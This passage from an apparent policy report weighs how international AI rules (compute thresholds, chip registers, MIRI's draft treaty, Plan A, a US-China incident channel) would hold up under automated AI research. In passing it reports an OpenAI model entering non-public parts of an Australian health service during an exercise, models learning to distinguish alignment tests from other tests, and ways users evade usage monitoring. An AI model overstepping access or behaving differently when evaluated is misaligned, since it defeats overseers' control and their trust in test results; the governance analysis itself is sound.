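The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its dates within a week of METR's assessment. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without its AI ones. The group reached its forecast in several ways:

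| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the growth in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
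| Running the group's full model, keeping only results that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

These methods are not independent, since several use METR's estimate or other data about Anthropic. The group says it published quickly and may have made modeling errors, though it doubts that any would overturn its main conclusions. It has previously been wrong in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

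Other forecasts give later dates. In February 2026, Kwa used a simplified version of the group's model to forecast 99% automation of AI research around 2032. This was before METR's assessment, so the newer evidence might bring his date forward. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel updated his view afterwards and expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. A treaty designer would have to treat both 2027 and the early 2030s as possible.

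### Whether a shortage of chips would hold the loop back

AI systems doing research would still have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A company could run a million copies of a very capable model and have most of them idle until chips were free for their experiments. Some experiments would also take a long time no matter how many researchers there were. The largest training runs usually last three to four months by the outside estimates that gw cites, so a team that needed the result of one before starting the next could finish only three or four a year.

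The formula for the loop can include a shortage of chips. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers raises useful research only by a factor of 2^a, where a is less than 1 because they compete for chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 1.5 and no shortage (a = 1), progress accelerates, and a doubling that took 12 months is followed by one that takes 9.5. With the same r and a = 0.5, the next doubling takes 13.5 months, so progress slows.

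Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the most extreme version of this objection. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled although its training compute didn't grow any faster, so extra research labor seems to have helped. He finds it more plausible that limited computing power would keep progress from exceeding several times today's pace, and the findings don't test this milder version. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

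Another difficulty is that some improvements help only in large training runs. If a company stopped adding chips, its AI researchers would never reach the scale at which the next such technique pays off. Estimates based on past progress would then overstate what research alone can achieve, because some of that progress came from bigger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects the error to be small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which is too short a time for runs to grow much. He has no company data to confirm this and asks the companies to publish it.

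Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. AI systems that only invented new designs would therefore be working on the smaller source of gains. But AI systems can also write and filter data, so this finding doesn't set a limit on the loop.

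### What faster research would do to each target

If software progress sped up, many slow processes would still take as long as they do now, but AI would change more during them. The next table shows how much AI would progress during several fixed periods, measured against the 2024–2025 rate, if it improved at twice that rate, as METR estimates for Anthropic, or at five times that rate.

| Period | Actual length | Progress at 2× | Progress at 5× |
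|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | 30 days | 2 months | 5 months |
| METR's work at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 13 months |
| Designing AISI's Zero Energy test | 5 months | 10 months | 25 months |
| Building a large data center | 2 years | 4 years | 10 years |
| Average treaty's wait to enter into force | 3.4 years | 6.8 years | 17 years |

*Computing infrastructure.* Chip factories and power lines would take as long to build as before, at least at first, but existing chips would become more dangerous much sooner as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold becomes ten times too high in about two years. At twice that pace, it takes only one. Even if a treaty froze the number of chips in the world, companies could therefore do more with them over time.

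Pachocki's proposal partly avoids this problem. Developers would agree on limits for pretraining loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of pretraining, so a better algorithm wouldn't let a developer get around the limit as it would with a compute threshold. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies for Anthropic that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If that also holds for closed models, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

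If AI automated research, the leading frontier developer might pull far ahead. A rival six months behind is half a doubling behind when doublings take a year, but two doublings behind when they take three months. Rules aimed at a few leaders would then cover more of the danger than they do now, because followers would take longer, relative to the pace of progress, to build anything comparable.

The leader's methods might also leak. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model's weights. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it considers even fragments of such knowledge valuable. A company with enough chips and a stolen recipe could reach the frontier in months. A list of named developers would miss that company, and a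 trigger based on last year's spending or revenue might too.

*Evaluation processes.* The institutions could keep their staff and access agreements, but their tests would become outdated sooner. If progress became twice as fast, the next network like Zero Energy would have to withstand ten months' worth of progress at the old rate before anyone used it. Testers might offset much of this by using AI agents to build tests more quickly, but they would then depend on the kind of system they were testing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's staff already find the abilities that matter for AI research harder to measure. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) examined 19 tests of alignment and 36 of capability and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds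 apart.

Safety-case duties could keep their wording if AI automated research, but each safety case would go out of date sooner. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report assessed the dangers of automated research from the models the company had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months after July 15, and Anthropic released a new flagship model that same month. If progress were five times faster, a review that took as long would be behind by more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

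The lists of risk categories would still include cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Their weakness would be that they omit automated AI research, which would be easy to add but harder to define. Lorica asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement, and companies already use AI to write most of their code. A rule that covered all such use would apply to ordinary work at every developer, but a rule limited to full automation would apply too late.

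### If AI also speeds up construction

Software progress alone would leave buildings as the slowest part of AI development. AI could fairly soon shorten some of the work on them, such as engineering design, scheduling and permit applications. xAI's 122-day conversion of a factory in Memphis suggests that money and organization can remove some delays even without better technology. Other delays are legal, and governments could choose to keep them.

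Robots would matter more, but companies would first have to manufacture them in large numbers, using factories, motors and metals whose supply also grows slowly. Chip production takes years to expand too, since TSMC estimates that a factory started now would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, they will at first run on chips from factories that already exist or are under construction, most of which governments could count today.

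If robots later built chip factories in months, a register of large sites would give much less advance notice, and inspectors might learn of a site only when it was nearly finished. But this would probably happen after the software loop had run for some time, so the physical targets would still be the last of the five to speed up.

### The last slow thing left

Automated research may be a reason to concentrate rules on chips and power. AI systems that do research have to run on chips, as do their experiments, so inspectors at a data center would be close to where the research happens, wherever the ideas came from. The AI Futures Project moved in this direction in November 2026, when it proposed verified disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power and separately proposed slowing AI by reallocating that power.

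These proposals concern how companies use chips, which can change within days. Faster research would make the number of chips a worse measure of danger, but it would make the buildings that hold them better places to intervene. A fixed limit of 20,000 chips would soon permit what it was meant to prevent, while a right to enter the building, see what the machines are doing and stop them would stay useful for much longer.

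How much governments could slow automated AI research by restricting chips also depends on how much computing the research needs, which is still debated. If it needs a great deal, restrictions could slow it, but they would be less urgent because it would already be running fairly slowly. If it needs little, it would run fast and restrictions would do little to slow it. Restrictions would be most worthwhile in the middle case that Davidson finds plausible, where AI research runs at several times today's pace and a shortage of chips keeps it from going faster.

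## Which international rule designs would last across several model generations

A right to enter a data center would outlast a limit on its chips, but inspectors also need rules that tell them which developers to visit and what to ask for. Eight designs cover most of what governments have tried and researchers have proposed:

- A fixed compute threshold. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and only the legislature can change that number.
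- A threshold relative to the most advanced models. Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(3) tells the European Commission to amend the Act's compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.
- A list of companies, like the 16 that first signed the Seoul commitments.
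- A register or cap on chips and data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility.
- Process duties, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, or the agreements that give CAISI access to unreleased models.
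- Bans on outcomes. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. One of its examples is launching nuclear weapons.
- A standing technical body with delegated power. MIRI's draft would create one to run inspections and revise technical limits.
- An incident channel, like the one the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026.

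A rule written in 2023 would by now have had to keep working after the arrival of reasoning models, the release of open-weight models a few months behind the frontier, and a change of government in Washington. A rule written today may also have to work when AI research is automated and when a state hides what it is doing. The table shows whether each design would still work under these conditions with only the powers it already contains.

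| Design | Reasoning models | Near-frontier open weights | Change of government | Automated research | State that conceals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Relative threshold | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| List of companies | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Register or cap on chips and sites | Yes | Partly | Partly | Register yes, cap no | Partly |
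| Process duties | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Bans on outcomes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Standing technical body | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Incident channel | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |

The last two columns involve the most guesswork, because no AI treaty with inspections exists yet.

A list of companies can pass one test and fail the next. The Seoul list named OpenAI, so it covered o1-mini however little compute OpenAI had used. But it did not name DeepSeek or Moonshot, and nobody could add them without their consent. Process duties are rated "partly" for open weights because they work only if the trigger applies to the developer before it publishes the weights.

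The grades for a change of government are based partly on US-China diplomacy. In 2024 US and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of US administration. The idea behind the Lima statement did survive, as Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

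A promise like this survives partly because it is easy to repeat. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as covering both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which could be very different rules. Compliance would also be hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that detailed regulation of AI in mobile devices such as weapons faces severe political obstacles, because few governments will let a rival examine their weapons. The ban therefore passes the test for a change of government but fails the test for concealment.

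### Clauses for updating a threshold

A compute threshold lasts longer if somebody can change it without a new treaty. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

Some treaties have similar clauses. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can approve the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and developing countries. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after they receive notice. A change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, made after the Salisbury poisoning,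 took a little over six months to come into force.

The next table shows how far a compute threshold would drift during each wait if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold or tenfold a year.

| Way of changing the rule | Wait after the decision | Drift at 3× a year | Drift at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | 3–6 months | 1.3–1.7× | 1.8–3.2× |
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× |
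| Chemical weapons lists, 2019–2020 | About 6 months | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| New treaty, average wait | 3.4 years | 42× | 2,500× |

Delegated power removes most of the delay, but only after members agree on what to change. They took 20 months after the Salisbury attack to agree on the new lists. A compute threshold that drifts threefold a year would drift about sixfold in that time.

Officials who can update a threshold also need to know which way to move it, because a threshold that marks danger has to fall over time, while one that marks the largest models has to rise. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act leaves the direction open. It cites better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but also says the threshold should reflect the state of the art, which could mean raising it. The Commission has so far kept it at 10^25 FLOP. An updating clause would work better if it named the goal,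 for example "the least compute with which anyone has trained a model that can do X", and left only the measurement to officials. Members would also want a safeguard against misuse, since an office that can lower a threshold quickly can usually raise it as quickly. One option is to let the office tighten a limit at once but require a vote to loosen it.

### The US-China incident channel

Besides their promise about military decisions, the United States and China have agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start an AI dialogue, after two years without an official one between their governments, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Bessent expected talks on a protocol to keep non-state groups from getting powerful models to begin within four to eight weeks, according to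 IAPS's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

The US and China could agree quickly on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents because they promised very little. On September 20, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the offer (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

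Neither the US nor China defined an incident. The White House refers to "super intelligence" incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026), while China's version refers to "AI-related incidents" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026), which sounds broader. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

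Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he called the agreement on military decisions one of the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's report of his remarks mentions no progress on the channel. That same week the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The two leaders expected to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

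Vague wording will help the channel outlast changes in AI but make it less useful in an emergency. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. The published statements don't make clear whether Washington should report such a case to Beijing. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

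A precise definition can still last if it refers to effects. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, countries agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose radiation might cross a border and affect safety abroad. That definition doesn't depend on the type of reactor. An AI version could cover any case where a model gains unauthorized access to computer systems in another country and causes harm above a certain level.

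Who runs an international agreement may matter as much as how it is worded. Asia Society argues that the Geneva dialogue between the United States and China ended mainly because general diplomats and White House officials ran it, with no technical institution behind them. Both countries still have this weakness. CAISI has most of the US government's expertise in testing frontier models but cannot control their release, and the White House pushed out CAISI's new director four days after he started in April 2026. China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. A channel between two permanent offices would be more likely to survive the next election than one between two ministers.

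### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft is stricter than anything governments have discussed. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek and Moonshot have trained models with four to six times the compute the ban would allow, so the ban would cover near-frontier developers that California's threshold misses. The separate limit on post-training also directly addresses reasoning models.

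The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. On the assumptions used earlier for large sites, 16 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^20 operations a day. They would need more than three years to reach 10^24, so a developer outside the monitored facilities could hardly break the ban by accident or in secret.

This protection would weaken if algorithms kept improving. If their efficiency tripled every year, whatever takes 10^24 FLOP when countries sign would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP three years later, and the same 16 chips could do it in about six weeks. The draft would let its technical body revise the limits without countries having to ratify each change. It would also restrict research into better AI methods, so that the limits would need changing less often.

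The restriction on research would make the numerical limits last, but it is also the hardest part to check. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they could easily miss researchers who work out a better training method on a whiteboard and test it on a few unregistered machines. If the restriction failed, the technical body would have to keep lowering the cluster limit until it covered ordinary workstations. MIRI's limits would therefore work for a good while, but probably not for decades unless research slowed.

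MIRI acknowledges that its proposed agreement has other drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and the agreement would hurt industry and financial markets. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks a race to superintelligence is even more dangerous. Governments that disagree are unlikely to accept a treaty this strict, even if its design is durable.

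### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project proposes slowing AI development rather than stopping it at a fixed level. Its international plan is a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a deal that starts with each country declaring its computing infrastructure. Everyone then pauses new training runs while inspectors check that chips run only existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give access to their models. The two powers also make sure that each can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down.

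The plan's most important number is the share of existing chips that governments could track down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the project estimates this share at 98.5%, because governments could use customer records and data centers are so large. Governments would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side's auditors can enter. The remaining 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be about 300,000. If one state controlled them all, it could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, three times as many as xAI used for Grok 4. But these chips would have many owners, and a state would have to gather them secretly.

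It is less clear who could change the rules. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would watch and threaten each other's chips, but has no actual procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap in a plan meant to last until 2040, because governments would repeatedly have to decide when a stronger model was safe to train.

The project's proposals for the United States alone, in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, contain more numbers, which it calls tentative:

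| Proposal | Example figure | How it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | 100% of a company's compute serves outside customers | The government lifts it when another measure is ready |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | The government adjusts the shares as it measures capabilities |
| Minimum age of models used for AI research | 9 months since training ended | The set of permitted models updates itself every day |
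| Maximum risk | 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | The government sets the cap and outside assessors estimate the risk |

The project would start the safety share at about 5% and raise it once auditors knew the rule was working. It gives no timetable for the other changes. A US agency could make them quickly, but under an international version of the rule, at least the US and China would have to agree on them and on who the auditors were.

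Rules based on percentages loosen as companies grow, though they look durable because they mention neither FLOP nor a particular chip. The minimum shares leave 5% of compute for making models more capable. If a company's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, after three years that 5% would equal 88% of all the compute it had at the start. The project expects officials to correct for this by measuring what models can do, so the rule would last only as long as officials could measure this well. The project also notes that fixed shares slow progress mostly at lower levels of capability, whereas it would rather slow progress later.

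The age rule works better with automated research because it gets stricter as progress speeds up. If progress ran at five times the 2024–2025 rate, a nine-month-old model would be behind by almost four years of progress at the old rate. People who doubt that AI will speed up research should also find the rule easier to accept, because they would expect to lose little by it. However, auditors would have to decide whether a given use of a model counts as AI research, and models already generate most of the code at AI companies.

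A cap on risk may need to change over time, because the right level depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. The 1% figure comes from an example in which three companies together run a 40% chance of an AI takeover, compared with 75% at full speed. If each company's risk is 1% a month and the months are independent, the total reaches 40% after about 17 months. If the dangerous period lasted three years, the same cap would allow a total of 66%, and officials would have to cut it to about half a percent a month to keep the total near 40%. Assessors would also have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk for an event that has never happened. The project warns that companies would press assessors for lower estimates and that a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

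A slowdown by one country alone would also be short-lived. The project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted, so acting alone could gain roughly a year at most. An international agreement might gain decades, but it would have to stay in force much longer.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this is where Plan A fails. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken an agreement, but it cannot give the country a reason to stay in as its leaders and relative power change. He also says many of the required verification systems don't exist yet. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, countries would leave with large stocks of chips they had not been using for AI research, and the race that followed would be faster than if they had never signed. Forethought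 thinks this matters little to someone already 99% sure of disaster, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10%. Countries' threats to destroy each other's chips are meant to prevent such a race, but those threats would have to remain believable for years.

### Watching models where people use them

Governments could oversee models when they are used instead of slowing their training. Ansari rated 20 ways of doing this as ready now, about two to three years away, five to ten years away, or speculative. The 15 he rated as ready are based on technology already in commercial use, though it may not be reliable enough for a regulator.

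Readiness also depends on who is trying to get around the controls. A user can spread suspicious requests over many accounts. A company can lie about which model it is running. Someone who retrains an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, although the hosting platform's checks may still work. Ansari found the methods adequate only when the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium skill.

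The ratings are one researcher's judgment. A second person rated seven of the methods, giving five the same rating and the other two a rating one step more cautious. The ratings are also based on evidence about commercial providers, so they are of little use for judging models that run on people's own computers. The researcher's conclusion that none of the methods is adequate against a highly capable state is still hard to dispute, because a state that controls the provider also controls the records inspectors see.

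In a treaty, oversight at the point of use would work better against a shared threat than for checking a rival's compliance. If China and the United States both wanted to stop criminals from using AI to attack power grids, each could require its cloud companies to check who their customers are and report suspicious use. But neither country could rely on the other's reports as proof that the other's government had no secret program.

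### Combining the designs

The longest-lasting designs either use general wording or regulate physical things. Bans, process duties and incident channels are worded generally enough to cover new technology, but this also makes violations hard to prove. Rules on chips and buildings apply to things inspectors can count, but the count becomes a poorer guide to danger as algorithms improve. Exact thresholds would be easier to enforce and closer to the risk if someone kept them up to date.

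An agreement could combine these designs so that one covers what another misses. It could include a register of large sites, a technical body that sets thresholds and runs tests, process duties for developers, a few bans and a channel for reporting incidents.

The compute threshold would miss a small reasoning model trained below it. But the register could require site owners to name their large customers, and the process duties could apply to every model those customers build. The agreement would then cover o1-mini, because OpenAI's other uses of chips would make it a large customer.

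Open-weight models are harder to regulate because they can't be recalled after publication. Tests of the leading developers' models would give governments a few months' warning before an open-weight model had the same abilities. Governments could use that time to fix vulnerable systems, and cloud providers could prepare to refuse dangerous uses. But with Kimi K3.1 Pro they would have had only about two months, which is little time for repairs. A ban would still apply to anyone who used the model for an attack.

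If a state hid a data center, satellite images and chip sales records would offer the best chance of finding it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can credibly confirm or deny their employers' claims. Inspectors who found a discrepancy could use the incident channel to ask about it before their governments made accusations. A small hidden site might still go undetected despite these measures.

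Combining designs protects least against a change of government, because one president can abandon several commitments on the same day. It would be safer to keep the incident channel in a separate agreement, because the two countries would most need to warn each other if the other commitments collapsed.

Asia Society expects US-China talks to produce a layered arrangement within one to two years, with technical contacts between experts, political supervision, and narrow measures on risks both sides already recognize, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The technical body would be the hardest part to add. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue in September but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Without such a body, Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate every new threshold themselves.
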